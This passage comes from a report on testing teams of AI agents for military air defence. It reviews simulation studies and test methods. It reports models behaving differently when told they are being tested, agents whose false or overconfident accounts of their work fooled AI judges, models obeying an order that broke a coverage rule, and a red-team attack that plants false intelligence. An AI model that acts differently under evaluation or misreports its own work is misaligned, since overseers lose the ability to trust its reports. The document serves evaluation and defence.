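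The researchers compared three ways of organising the defence. In the commander team, one model gives orders to all four defenders, much as the orchestrator on the coast directs its sub-agents. In the consensus team, each defender has its own model and scores the tasks it could take, and an automatic auction gives each task to the highest bidder. Defenders in the independent team score tasks the same way but have no auction, so two may chase the same intruder. All the teams, including the intruders, used the same inexpensive model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The teams played 900 games from 30 starting positions, under five sets of radio conditions.

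In games without falsified reports, intruders got past the consensus team 15 per cent of the time, the independent team 29 per cent and the commander team 32 per cent. The table shows, in percentage points, how much each problem changed a team's breach rate compared with a perfect network.

| Problem | Commander | Consensus | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages lost in bursts | +10 | 0 | +8 |
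| One defender reports a false position | +12 | +5 | +3 |
| Radios reach only nearby defenders | +18 | −2 | +12 |

Each figure comes from comparing only 60 games with another 60, so most of the changes could be due to chance. The clearest change is the commander team's 18-point rise, but even its margin of error runs from 1 to 36 points. The rise probably occurred because, with short-range radios, only 61 per cent of the orders that would have changed a defender's task arrived, whereas a cut-off defender in the consensus team could still act on its own scores. The commander also believed at least one false report in 55 of the 60 games that contained them.

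Losing the same average share of messages one at a time, instead of in bursts, changed no team's breach rate by more than 2 points. If the difference between isolated and burst losses is real, a test plan that specifies only the share of lost messages could miss the kind of loss that affects breach rates.

The consensus team stood out because of its auction, which is ordinary software. Decentralisation alone does not explain the result, since the independent team was also decentralised and did hardly better than the commander team. On a perfect network, the auction never let two defenders take the same task, while the independent team had duplicates in 68 per cent of checks. The researchers had also designed the scoring formula by hand so that a defender would go after every known intruder. Similar software on the coast could have prevented the same two fighters from being booked for both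 an escort and a patrol. It would still need working radios, since the consensus team had duplicates in 27 per cent of checks when radio range was short.

### How much the model may decide

In those games, the consensus team's models could only choose among prepared settings, and they could not direct a defender to ignore a known intruder. Ullah and colleagues then gave the models more authority, letting them set 12 weights in the scoring formula and multiply the value of chasing each intruder by anything from 0 to 2. The breach rate rose from 15 to 53 per cent. Once one intruder was known, the inexpensive model usually put too little weight on watching and scouting, and intruders went unseen for more of the game.

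Ullah and colleagues chose this comparison after seeing results, which calls for some caution. But the effect is unlikely to be chance, because the margin of error runs only from 30 to 45 points.

GPT-6.1 Sol, a near-frontier model, did not have this problem. With high authority, it let intruders through in 7 of 30 games, compared with 23 of 30 for the inexpensive model in the same games. However, the inexpensive model also had 7 breaches with low authority, so the stronger model's extra authority brought no measurable benefit. GPT-6.1 Sol also played these games only on a perfect network. The results therefore give more support for restricting a weak model's authority than for expanding a strong model's.

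The commander team did better with the stronger model. With falsified reports, intruders got through in 4 of 60 games when GPT-6.1 Sol was in command and in 22 of 60 when the inexpensive model was. The weakness of central command in this game was therefore partly due to the model used.

In a smaller trial with five starting positions, the researchers added birds and civilian drones and gave the models a picture of each object in the air. GPT-6.1 Sol lost no defenders to harmless objects. The researchers then changed the intruders' pictures to show drones built from stuffed birds. Although two of the four pictures showed the drone in someone's hand, GPT-6.1 Sol as commander sent nobody after the disguised intruders in 61 per cent of its decisions about them, up from 16 per cent. Adding one sentence warning that some intruders might look like birds cut this to 25 per cent, but the researchers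 already knew the disguise, and an enemy would choose one that the defenders had not thought of.

The game's main weakness is that its clock stops while a model generates an answer. GPT-6.1 Sol typically took 5.7 seconds to answer, so in a real 40-second raid it could have made about 7 decisions instead of 40. The game also takes place on a flat plane with perfect sensors, and it ends early. In half of the four-intruder games without a breach, at least one intruder was still flying when time ran out.

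### Choosing what to attack

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) tested whether models planning strikes would propose unlawful targets in a simulated air war among six invented countries. Drinkall ran 30 simulations with each of three models. In each simulation, a single model controlled all six countries for 14 turns, and each country could take up to three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Five of these actions were attacks on purely civilian places, such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and another five were attacks on places with both civilian and military uses, such as a bridge or a power station.

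Llama 3.1 attacked at least one civilian target in two thirds of its simulations, GPT-4o in about a third and Gemini 2.5 in a sixth. Drinkall also assigned each civilian or dual-use target an expected number of civilian deaths, estimated from past attacks. The average expected deaths per strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five, so a test that stopped early would have understated the expected harm to civilians.

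Llama 3.1 averaged about 3.5 civilian strikes per simulation, or 1.4 per cent of the maximum 252 actions. Choosing from the menu at random would have produced about 42. The models therefore usually avoided civilian targets, but a small chance per action added up over a long simulation. The menu also made the task easier by labelling the hospital as a hospital, whereas a strike planner on the coast would have to identify buildings itself.

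Half of the actions on the menu were strikes, which may also have made the results worse by pushing the models towards force. No human players faced the same choices, so it is impossible to say whether the models were more or less careful than officers would have been. All three models are now old.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, most of them newer, on 136 situations from real conflicts since 1945, with names and places removed. Many contained a legal difficulty, such as human shields or a military target beside a protected building. Claude Opus 4.6 complied with the law in 92 per cent of the cases where a legal limit applied. Llama-3.2-3B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, did so in 31 per cent. The models that broke the law most often also mentioned the relevant limit least often, so they probably overlooked it more often than they chose to ignore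 it.

A command post that loses its link to a data centre may have to rely on a small model. Developers often compress such models by storing their numbers less precisely. When Li and colleagues reduced Llama-3.2-3B from 16 bits per number to 4, its compliance fell from 31 to 7.5 per cent. They compressed only small models, and a large one might lose less. Even so, a force that tests a model and then fields a compressed version cannot assume that the test results apply to it.

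The study is also relevant to the appeals court's worry that a model might shut down during operations. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8 per cent of the scenarios and GPT-5.4 Pro refused 18 per cent. The refusals depended more on the politics of the conflict than on how violent the scenario was. All the commercial models refused scenarios from the Arab-Israeli conflict, but none refused any from the former Soviet region, although Li and colleagues judged the violence there to be similar. Versions made for military customers may behave differently.

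The weakest part of the study is the marking. Experts in military law wrote the checklists, but three of the AI models under test applied them, so each had one of three votes on whether its own answers were lawful. This can't explain the gap between 92 and 31 per cent, but it makes small differences between the leading models hard to trust.

### An order that conflicts with a rule

A model that receives orders must sometimes refuse one. In *A Policy-Aware Edge LLM-RAG Framework for Internet of Battlefield Things Mission Orchestration*, Solanki, Praharaj and colleagues (2026) simulated a military checkpoint with four gates, guarded by drones, ground vehicles and robots. For each order, software looked up the three most relevant rules, and a model turned the order into commands for the devices. The same model, with different instructions, then checked the result. Four small open-weight models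 each received the same ten orders.

One order was to send everything to the east gate immediately, although a rule required at least one device at each gate. Some small models obeyed the order and left other gates unguarded. They probably had the rule in view, because the sample prompt that Solanki and colleagues print tells the model to keep the gates covered. In Chen's experiments, by contrast, models broke rules that a summary had left out.

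Whether this counted as a failure depended on the marking standard. The strict standard required the model to take every necessary action and follow every rule. The lenient one required only that the mission broadly succeed, so a model could pass even if it had left gates empty. Llama-3.1-8B scored 80 per cent on the lenient standard and 70 per cent on the strict one. On the coast, an officer might order every battery to cover the port during a raid. An orchestrator that obeyed would leave the air base uncovered, and a tester who checked only whether it had followed the order would record a success.

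Ten orders are far too few to measure reliability. The smallest model, Gemma-2B, passed all ten on both standards, but a model that failed a quarter of such orders would still pass all ten about 6 per cent of the time. The checker was the same model as the planner, so it was not independent.

### Comparing AI tools with crews

The US Air Force has compared AI planning tools with people in its DASH experiments in Las Vegas. Henley (2025), in *Air Force experiments with AI boosts battle management speed accuracy*, reports that the tools in DASH 2 made recommendations in under ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as people working alone. More options are useful only if they work. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* contrasts the Air Force's enthusiasm with a general's caution. A hurried officer could easily miss the errors in AI-made plans,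 which the general describes as subtle in Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, giving the example of a sensor that does not suit the weather.

The third experiment, in September 2025, also measured the quality of plans. American, Canadian and British personnel worked on problems such as planning an airstrike or protecting a disabled ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, they took about 19 minutes to produce plans, and 48 per cent of the plans were viable. For the best AI tool, 97 per cent were viable, and the tools were up to 90 per cent faster. The organisers saw no hallucinations, meaning invented or irrelevant output.

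This is the best public evidence that AI tools can outperform people at part of the job, and it supports the argument that delay has a downside. But the comparison was skewed in the tools' favour. The colonel in charge, John Ohlund, told Breaking Defense in *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the problems were deliberately outside the participants' normal training. The participants had an hour and about 20 pages of unfamiliar briefing material. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up all the data and converted the written briefings beforehand. The Air Force also compared people in general with whichever tool turned out best, and it gives no viability score for the other tools.

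Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use, and that proposing plans is only one of 13 steps towards an order that units can carry out. The published score also measures each plan separately, so it would not reveal a clash between an air defence plan and a strike plan.

### Crisis games and what changes the answers

Other experiments put models in charge of simulated governments. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that most models escalated conflicts, sometimes suddenly, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national security experts. Newer studies use better models, and matter for coordination mainly because they show how easily a change in the set-up alters a model's behavior.

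Time pressure can change which model performs best. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play rival nuclear powers in 21 games, with 329 turns in all. Without a deadline, Claude won all its games against other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With a deadline, Claude won a third and GPT-5.2 won three quarters. The sample is small, but anyone who had tested these models only without a deadline would have picked the wrong model for a crisis with a deadline.

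Asking a model the same question again can also change its answer. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) put 151 written scenarios to eight models in thousands of variations and collected about 380,000 answers. They asked each question five times, with the options in random order. On questions about escalation, all five answers agreed only 43 per cent of the time. The multiple-choice format is unlike the work of a command post, but the result suggests that a model should not be judged on one run per scenario.

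The language a model reasons in can also affect what it recommends. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game that nine models played in different languages. According to Jensen and colleagues, some recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese than in English. Coalition staffs who give an agent the same problem in different languages could therefore receive different advice.

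*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) reports that models were less willing to start a war when told they were being tested, which is a problem for anyone who runs simulations. Twenty models rated their willingness to start a war from 0 to 100 in 32 situations. In half of the 12,800 trials, the prompt began with an added sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values. Average willingness fell from 21 to 7 with that sentence, and every model moved in the same direction. The models' apparent priorities also changed. The chance of success had the largest effect on the ratings of 17 models without the sentence, while civilian casualties had the largest effect on the ratings of 12 models with it.

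Chupilkin used an unusually blunt sentence and a very simple task, so the effect may differ in size elsewhere. But a model that recognises a simulation as a safety test might behave more carefully there than in a command post.

### An experiment that would come closer

The simulations show that these failures can happen, and their matched comparisons show what makes some of them more likely. They can't show how often a fielded system would fail, partly because the researchers decided how often each situation would arise. Across all the teams in the perimeter game, intruders got through in about 8 per cent of games when there were two and 44 per cent when there were four. With the same defenders, the overall rate would be about 11 per cent if nine raids in ten involved two intruders, and 40 per cent if nine in ten involved four.

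These studies also don't report how often agents endanger their own side's aircraft, which is the central risk on the coast. *IFPV* (2026), a proposal for generating and checking military plans, points out that some studies use language models as players or judges without connecting them closely to a detailed simulator, so their results may show only that a plan sounds plausible.

A better experiment would connect the exact agent versions that a force intends to field to a detailed air defence simulator that keeps running while they generate responses, with an ordinary crew on watch. Strike aircraft would return during some of the raids, and testers would add a moved corridor, a broken transponder and lost messages, first separately and then together. The testers would count the friendly aircraft that the agents recommended shooting down, the missiles that got through and the interceptors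 that the crew used.

Different crews would face the same raids with their existing software and no agents. This would supply the comparison with human crews that most of the simulations lack. Testers could also replace one agent at a time with conventional software. *Generalized Intelligence for Tactical Decision-Making* (2025), for instance, describes a design in which a standard matching algorithm assigns interceptors to targets at the start and a language model revises the assignments at each later step. Testers could have the algorithm make every assignment in some of the raids to see whether the language model improves on it.

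To turn the results into an expected failure rate, the force would still have to estimate how often each kind of raid would occur in war. Those estimates would be uncertain, and an enemy could make them wrong by changing tactics. But a commander could still see the failure rate for each kind of raid and decide in which kinds to use the agents.

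## Tests that can find failures before deployment

An exercise with a real crew and a detailed simulator comes late in development, because the agents must already work together. Cheaper tests can find many of the same failures earlier, and one method works before anyone has written code. Testers need a way to choose what to try, a record of what the agents did, and a way to judge whether they did it correctly. Judging is often the hardest part, because officers can solve the same problem in several acceptable ways.

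### Analysing the control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) requires only a description of the system. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, developed it for accidents in which every component works as designed. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, such as shooting down a friendly aircraft. They then draw the control structure, a diagram showing which orders each person, agent and piece of software can give and what information each receives in return.

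For every order in the diagram, the analysts ask when it could cause harm. The person or agent responsible might fail to give it when it is needed, or might give it in the wrong conditions, too early, too late or out of sequence. The order might also stay in force for too long or too short a time. The analysts then look for causes, mainly by asking what that person or agent believes at that moment and where the belief comes from.

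For example, the strike planner assigned the two fighters as escorts while the allocation agent was relying on them to patrol over the port. The diagram would show that the allocation agent depends on the patrol but receives no message when the patrol changes. Developers could add that message before building anything.

STPA shows how a failure could happen but not how often it would. It also can't predict what a language model will do with two conflicting notes. Its diagram of the control structure goes out of date when an agent finds a new data source or calls on a new sub-agent. Richard and colleagues give the method a modest role. They suggest sketching the control structure and using the sketch to decide where testers should plant errors later.

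### Sampling from an operating envelope

Another method starts with a written operating envelope, the conditions in which the force intends to trust the agents. For the coast, the envelope might include up to 20 incoming missiles, up to six friendly aircraft and no more than one radar out of action. Testers draw scenarios from these conditions, run the agents in each and record the results. Makers of self-driving cars similarly test each skill a car needs in sample scenarios.

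A good sample finds common failures and shows where in the envelope the agents do worst. It cannot find failures in conditions that the envelope leaves out, and it easily misses rare coincidences. Suppose a return corridor moves on 1 night in 10, the watch changes soon afterwards on 1 in 5 of those nights, and a returning aircraft has a broken transponder on 1 night in 50. If the transponder fails independently of the other two events, all three coincide on 1 night in 2,500. A random sample of 400 nights would have about a 15 per cent chance of including such a night.

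A broken transponder and a moved corridor would probably coincide more often in a real war, because heavy fighting both damages aircraft and forces planners to move corridors. Testers can include more nights with broken transponders, as long as they don't report the resulting failure rate as the one to expect in service.

### Covering combinations

Combinatorial testing is a systematic way to look for coincidences. Testers list the factors that might matter and a few levels for each. For example, the corridor might stay put, move once or move twice, and the watch might change before the move, after it or not at all. Ten factors with three levels each give 59,049 combinations, which would take almost seven years to run at an hour per test.

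Testers can run far fewer tests by covering every pair of levels from different factors instead of every full combination. Ten factors with three levels each form 45 pairs of factors, and each of these has nine possible pairs of levels, so there are 405 pairs of levels to cover. Each test sets all ten factors, so it covers 45 of the 405. With well-chosen settings, fewer than twenty tests cover them all.

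Pairwise testing can find a failure that needs three or more conditions at once only if a test happens to combine them. The same ten factors have 3,240 three-way combinations, and one test covers 120 of those. Twenty tests could therefore cover at most 2,400, leaving out at least a quarter. Covering all of them takes at least 27 tests, and in practice a few dozen, which is still few enough to run in a simulator.

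The method relies on a finding from conventional software, where most faults depend on only one or two factors. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has shown that this holds for teams of agents, and that the evidence is weakest for how the agents are organised. They still suggest including organisation as a factor, for example by running the same raids with one orchestrator and with sub-agents that talk to each other directly. Studies they cite found that the software framework connecting the agents affected performance about as much as the choice of model did. Comparing the results with predictions based on tests of the single agents would show how much of the problem comes from combining the agents.

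Because agents vary from run to run, testers also have to repeat each combination.

### When several plans are acceptable

Testers need an oracle, which is a standard or procedure for deciding whether observed behaviour was correct. They can calculate the right flight path for an interceptor, but a command decision rarely has only one right answer. Officers facing an unidentified track four minutes away might fire at once, send a fighter to look, or wait 30 seconds for a second radar, and experienced colleagues could defend any of these choices.

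Testers will fail some good plans if they compare the agents' plans with a single model answer, but if they accept any plan an expert finds reasonable, they may pass one that rests on a false claim the expert never saw.

One solution is to check for properties that every acceptable plan must have. For example, no plan should assign the same fighters to two places at once or aim an interceptor at an aircraft that an officer has identified as friendly. Software can check these properties in thousands of runs. But a plan can have them all and still be poor, for instance if it uses the last interceptors on the least dangerous missile.

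Even when testers don't know the best plan, they can also change the input in ways that should have a known effect on the output. Renaming the aircraft should change nothing. A new, confirmed report that a track is friendly should never make the agents more willing to fire at it. These tests find inconsistent behaviour, but an agent that is consistently wrong will pass.

To assess the judgement that remains, a force needs a panel of officers who rate plans without knowing whether people or agents wrote them. The force should first measure how often the officers agree. If two officers agree on only 70 per cent of plans, an agent that agrees with one of them 70 per cent of the time is doing as well as a colleague would. The panel is expensive, and its members may all miss the same problems.

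Richard and colleagues conclude that testers can improve their test oracles for particular claims, but that nobody can yet specify correct behaviour for open-ended mission reasoning. Correct answers are easier to specify for the facts behind a plan, such as which return corridor is in force, because officers should all agree on these even though they may disagree about whether to fire.

### Checking each step

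To check those facts, testers need a log of every tool call, message and memory lookup in a run. They write rules about the order and content of these events, and a program checks every log against them. One rule might require the identification agent to look up the current corridor before labelling a track. Another might require an order to hold fire to remain in the agent's working context after the agent's software summarises its history. These rules still work when agents phrase their messages differently or developers replace the model.

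Testers can also replace a tool with a stand-in that gives a known response. If the stand-in for a radar returns an error, the log shows whether the agent reports the missing data, tries another source or invents a position.

Step checks catch cases where an agent uses the wrong tool, invents values, takes actions in a dangerous order or reaches a correct answer in the wrong way. They depend on complete logs and on someone having thought of the right rule. Reading the logs by hand could reveal errors that no rule covers, but the logs are so long that many testers have another AI model read them.

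### AI models as judges

An AI judge uses written marking instructions to assess from the log of a run whether the run succeeded. It is fast and cheap, and it can detect problems that nobody wrote a rule for. But the log usually includes the agent's account of its reasoning, which may be wrong.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) measured how much a false account of an agent's work can mislead an AI model judging it. The researchers collected 800 runs of agents doing web tasks such as booking and shopping, and had nine AI models judge them. Another model then rewrote the agents' reasoning but left the actions and screenshots unchanged. In one task, an agent had to book a stay from 30 March but clicked on 31 March. A judge correctly failed the run, but passed it when the rewritten reasoning claimed that the agent had selected 30 March and that the website had confirmed it.

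The study reports that such rewriting raised false positives, meaning failed runs that a judge passed, by up to 90 per cent in relative terms. With invented claims of progress, GPT-4o's false positives rose by 27 percentage points, from about 29 to about 56 per cent of failed runs. The stronger judges did better in absolute terms, although o4-mini's rate more than doubled in one condition, from roughly 6 to 14 per cent. A confident tone without invented facts typically added 5 to 10 percentage points to the false-positive rate.

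The problem also appeared without rewriting. The researchers gave two agents the same 50 web tasks and told one to sound confident and play down any problems. The two succeeded about equally often, but the judges overstated the confident agent's success rate by about 20 percentage points.

GPT-4o's increase fell from 27 points to 18 when the judges were warned not to trust the reasoning. Stronger measures, such as removing the reasoning, led judges to mark more successful runs as failures. *Gaming the Judge* concludes that these fixes mostly make a judge stricter and do little to help it tell real progress from false claims.

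These were web tasks, and current models may be harder to fool. But GPT-4o was also misled, by a smaller margin, when it read text descriptions instead of screenshots, so poor image reading was not the only cause. A command post's logs would be mostly text, and an enemy who could influence what the agents write might also influence the judge.

Other studies that Richard and colleagues cite had mixed results. In a set of web runs marked by experts, no judge did well on every type of task. In another study, verdicts changed when researchers reworded the marking instructions without changing their meaning. On software tasks, however, judges that gathered their own evidence were nearly as reliable as humans. In the coastal case, such a judge would look up the corridor for itself instead of relying on the identification agent.

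Richard and colleagues recommend using AI judges to explore and sort runs, not to certify a system. People could then read the runs the judge flags, plus a random sample of those it passes to estimate how many failures it missed.

### Planting errors at handovers

Fault injection tests how a system handles an error. Testers take a message from a clean run, alter it and pass it to the next agent. For example, they might change "unknown, possibly friendly" to "hostile" before the message reaches the allocation agent. The log shows whether any agent checks the label against its source, how far the error spreads, and whether the officer learns that the identification was uncertain.

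Testers can use the catalogue of 14 failure types by Cemri and colleagues as a checklist. The coastal orchestrator exchanges messages with three sub-agents, which makes six handovers if each direction counts separately. Trying every failure type at every handover would take at most 84 tests, not counting repeats. Testers can also plant mistakes that the agents made in earlier runs, which are more realistic than invented ones.

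A related technique, fuzzing, uses software to generate many slightly damaged messages. It shows which handovers reduce an error and which make it worse. Testers can do the same with memory by changing one stored item and nothing else in the scenario, then comparing the result with a run that has no memory.

Testers need to plant plausible errors, such as a valid corridor from yesterday's plan, as well as obvious ones. The usual checks on format and range would catch a garbled position, so testers who planted only garbled positions could wrongly conclude that the handovers were safe. Fault injection shows only how the team handles an error, so testers also need ordinary runs to learn how often the agents would make that error themselves.

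### Attacking the assembled system

A red team tries to make the whole system fail. On the coast, it might jam one radar, wait for the identification agent to turn to an intelligence database, and plant a false report there. Neither the radar test nor the database test would reveal this vulnerability. The red team records whether a dangerous recommendation reached an officer and, if one did, uses the logs to work out how.

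Richard and colleagues recommend that red teams also create ordinary trouble, such as resource shortages, partial system failures or unexpected changes in the situation, so that red teaming helps against accidents as well as enemies. They consider red teaming immature for teams of agents and note that no one, including the leading AI companies, has published a standard procedure.

Red teaming can prove that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has none, since the red team may have lacked time, skill or luck, and the enemy will have longer to prepare. Red teams also choose the most promising attacks, so their success rate is not an estimate of how often the system would fail in normal use.

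### Replaying recorded runs

Testers can replay a run if software has recorded everything that entered the agents from outside, including the model's responses, the tools' outputs and any retrieved documents. They run the agents again with the recorded inputs in place of live ones. If they change one input and the recommendation changes, that input probably influenced the original recommendation. Testers can also keep difficult runs and repeat them after every software update.

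Replaying the record of an exercise is a good way to find out why a failure happened, because a live rerun might take a different course. It can also expose failures that nearly happened. For example, testers could remove one aircraft's transponder replies from the record of a successful exercise and see whether the agents still recognise the aircraft.

But a recording contains only the responses to queries that the agents made at the time. If a changed input leads an agent to query another radar, the recording won't include that radar's response, and testers need a simulator to supply one. The same problem arises if the agents redirect a fighter, because the recorded aircraft will still follow its original course. Richard and colleagues add that a replay shows only that testers can reproduce the recorded configuration, which may differ from the system in the field.

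### Which tests would catch the moved corridor

In the coastal failure, the strike planner moved the return corridor, but a handover note written at the watch change restored the old one with a newer time. The identification agent therefore misjudged the friendly aircraft with the broken transponder. Tests of the separate parts would have missed this. The other methods would have had these chances:

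| Method | Earliest stage | Would it catch the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| STPA | Design | Yes, if the analysts ask who can write a corridor into the shared memory. They would find two writers and no rule for choosing between them. |
| Random sampling | Whole-system test | Probably not in a few hundred scenarios. |
| Pairwise tests, final answer only | Whole-system test | Only if one test happens to combine the moved corridor, the later watch change and the broken transponder. |
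| Step checks | Integration | Yes, in any run where the agent uses the old corridor, even if every transponder works. |
| AI judge | Integration | Uncertain. The agent's reasoning would state that it had used the latest corridor, and the judge might believe it. |
| Fault injection | Integration | Yes, if testers plant an old corridor with a newer time. |
| Red teaming | Whole-system test | Possibly, if the team looks for accidents as well as attacks. |
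| Replay | After a recorded exercise | Yes, if the corridor moved in that exercise and testers silence a transponder. |

Testers can catch this failure reliably with the least effort by combining two of the methods. The agent makes the wrong recommendation only when three conditions occur together, and pairwise tests may miss that combination. But it starts using the wrong corridor as soon as two of them occur, the move and the later watch change. A pairwise plan with both as factors must include that pair. Testers who check which corridor the agent used would therefore see the error even without a broken transponder, provided they repeat the test often enough for the faulty handover note to appear.

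The table makes the methods look more effective than they are, because it is easy to design a test for a known failure. To find this one before the event, somebody would have had to choose the watch change as a factor and write a rule about the corridor. STPA is the most likely source of both ideas and takes a few analysts' time, so it makes sense to do it first. A full exercise with a crew is still needed to find out whether the air defence officer would have stopped the shot.

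### What the Pentagon's 2024 documents require

The Pentagon published guidance on several of these tests before it launched Agent Network. In May 2024 its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) issued four frameworks, which cover AI models on their own, their integration into larger systems, their use by people, and operational testing (CDAO, 2024). The office's website presents them as guides to what testers should consider when planning, which leaves each programme to set its own standards.

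*DoD Manual 5000.101*, which the Department of Defense's operational test office issued in December 2024, contains firmer requirements. At the integration level, testers must examine how an AI model interacts with other components, its users and the whole system. They must consider whether compressing the model for different hardware changes its behaviour, which was a serious problem for the small models in WARBENCH. They must also assess the consequences of errors and describe any unexpected behaviour that emerges when the parts interact.

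For operational testing, the manual requires a set of test data that the developers never see. The data must represent real operations, allow for erroneous inputs and include examples unlike those in training. Testers must also find out whether users can predict what the system will do, and whether they notice and react when it does something unexpected. Separate tests of how well the system survives attack must include data poisoning, in which an enemy tampers with the data used to train or test a model.

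The manual recommends combinatorial, fuzz and differential testing, among other methods. Differential testing compares similar systems and treats any disagreement as a sign of a fault. This works well for calculations but poorly for command decisions, where two good planning agents may propose different plans.

Many of these requirements would suit AI agents, but the manual states that it "does not apply to reinforcement learning, generative AI, and other advanced types". It focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and says it will be updated when test procedures for the other types mature. On the coast, it could cover a conventional model that classifies radar tracks, but not a language model that leaves out the corridor when it shortens the briefing. Testers can still apply the manual's methods to agents voluntarily.

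There is no public sign that the Pentagon has replaced the frameworks or the manual. The Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, which has entries up to July 2026, still lists the manual with its original date and no changes. CDAO listed the four frameworks among the resources on its old website. When it became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, it moved its public resources to a new website, and the announcement carried by Newsroom America mentions no change to the frameworks. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) comes from a different office and covers testing during development, so it adds to the frameworks.

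The manual therefore still appears to exclude generative AI, five months after the launch of Agent Network. The Pentagon's general rules on operational testing still apply to programmes that use such models, but the manual's specific requirements for AI do not.

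## What a clean test record can and cannot show

Suppose the agents on the coast go through 300 simulated raids and never recommend firing at a friendly aircraft. This record rules out frequent failures, but the failure rate could still be unacceptable in a war.

If the agents fail with probability p in each run, and the runs are independent, the chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers find the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. For large n, that value is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug regulators use it for side effects that no patient in a trial suffered, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

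After 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, testers would have had at most a 5 per cent chance of seeing no failures. Agents that failed 1 per cent of the time would make about 100 errors in 10,000 recommendations, though the true rate may be far lower, even zero.

Ruling out lower rates takes many more runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that testers need 2,995 clean runs to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 in this sense, and 29,956 to rule out 1 in 10,000. At an hour per raid, 29,956 runs would take one simulator, running continuously, almost three and a half years. A hundred simulators could finish in two weeks, but no force could put a real crew through that many raids.

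A single failure raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n. Developers will usually fix the fault, but the earlier runs were of the unfixed system, so the count has to start again. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) points out that developers may also have tuned a system to pass this kind of test. If they tuned it on the same 300 raids, the clean record is little evidence of how it would perform on others.

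Testers also have to recognise failures. If they miss half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate after 300 apparently clean runs is 2 per cent, not 1. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) reran a benchmark's own grading software on the saved work of five agents, each with 15 to 24 recorded passes on professional tasks. Between 2 and 9 of each agent's passes became failures.

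The number of clean runs needed depends partly on how much worse it would be to field a system wrongly than to delay it needlessly. Kaur calculates this number for a decision-maker who thinks a system is equally likely to have a certain failure rate or half that rate, and who would field it only at the lower rate. If wrongly fielding the system is 10 times as bad as needlessly delaying it, the decision-maker needs 458 clean runs when the higher rate is 1 in 100, and about 46,000 when it is 1 in 10,000. If it is 100 times as bad, both numbers double. People who want to field agents quickly and people who want evidence first disagree partly about how much worse one mistake is than the other, which testing cannot determine.

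### Ten runs of the same raid

The rule of three assumes independent runs, but testers often repeat each scenario. Suppose the 300 runs consist of 30 raids, each run ten times. If a raid contains nothing that would mislead the agents, running it nine more times adds little evidence.

The standard correction divides the number of runs by the "design effect", which is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same scenario. A correlation of 0 means that a repeat is as informative as a new scenario, and 1 means that every repeat gives the same result as the first run. With ten runs per raid and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The 300 runs then provide as much information as about 158 independent runs, and the limit rises from 1 to about 1.9 per cent.

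The formula assumes that the scenarios are independent and have equal numbers of runs and the same correlation. If the numbers of runs are unequal, their average is a reasonable substitute, according to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026).

Kaur adds that putting the reduced number of runs into the rule of three is only a rough approximation, and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary between scenarios. For the 30 raids, that model gives a limit of about 1.4 per cent. The table shows both calculations for several correlations.

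| Correlation within a raid | 300 runs are worth | Limit from the design effect | Limit from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 158 | 1.9% | 1.4% |
| 0.3 | 81 | 3.7% | 2.3% |
| 0.77 | 38 | 7.9% | 5.7% |

The last two correlations come from real agents. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested models on GAIA, a benchmark on which agents search the web and use other tools. They ran most questions 64 times. The correlation ranged from 0.30 for GPT-4o on the hardest questions to 0.77 for GPT-5 on easier ones. Sediqin and colleagues found 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 on their professional tasks. A more consistent agent has a higher correlation, so testers learn less about the agent by repeating a scenario.

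These figures describe ordinary success and failure, and the correlation for rare, dangerous errors may be quite different. *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026) reports one set of 1,000 related measurements that was worth about 217 independent ones for estimating the median and about 621 for estimating the 95th percentile. Testers who use a correlation from average scores may therefore get the wrong limit.

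More repeats cannot make up for too few scenarios. If the correlation is 0.1, the design effect implies that repeated runs of one raid, however many, provide no more information than ten independent runs. Under the less strict beta-binomial model, running each of the 30 raids 100 times would give a limit of about 0.4 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for 3,000 independent runs.

Mustahsan and colleagues recommend spreading a fixed number of runs across as many different tasks as possible. In their example of 400 runs, the standard error of the average score is 68 per cent smaller with 100 tasks run four times each than with 10 tasks run 40 times each. For the coast, that means writing new raids with different corridors, weather and missile directions.

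Red teams can also overcount their trials. An expert who tries a hundred attacks, each based on what the last one revealed, has run one trial by Kaur's reckoning. A second trial would have to start afresh, preferably with a different expert.

### How much agents vary from run to run

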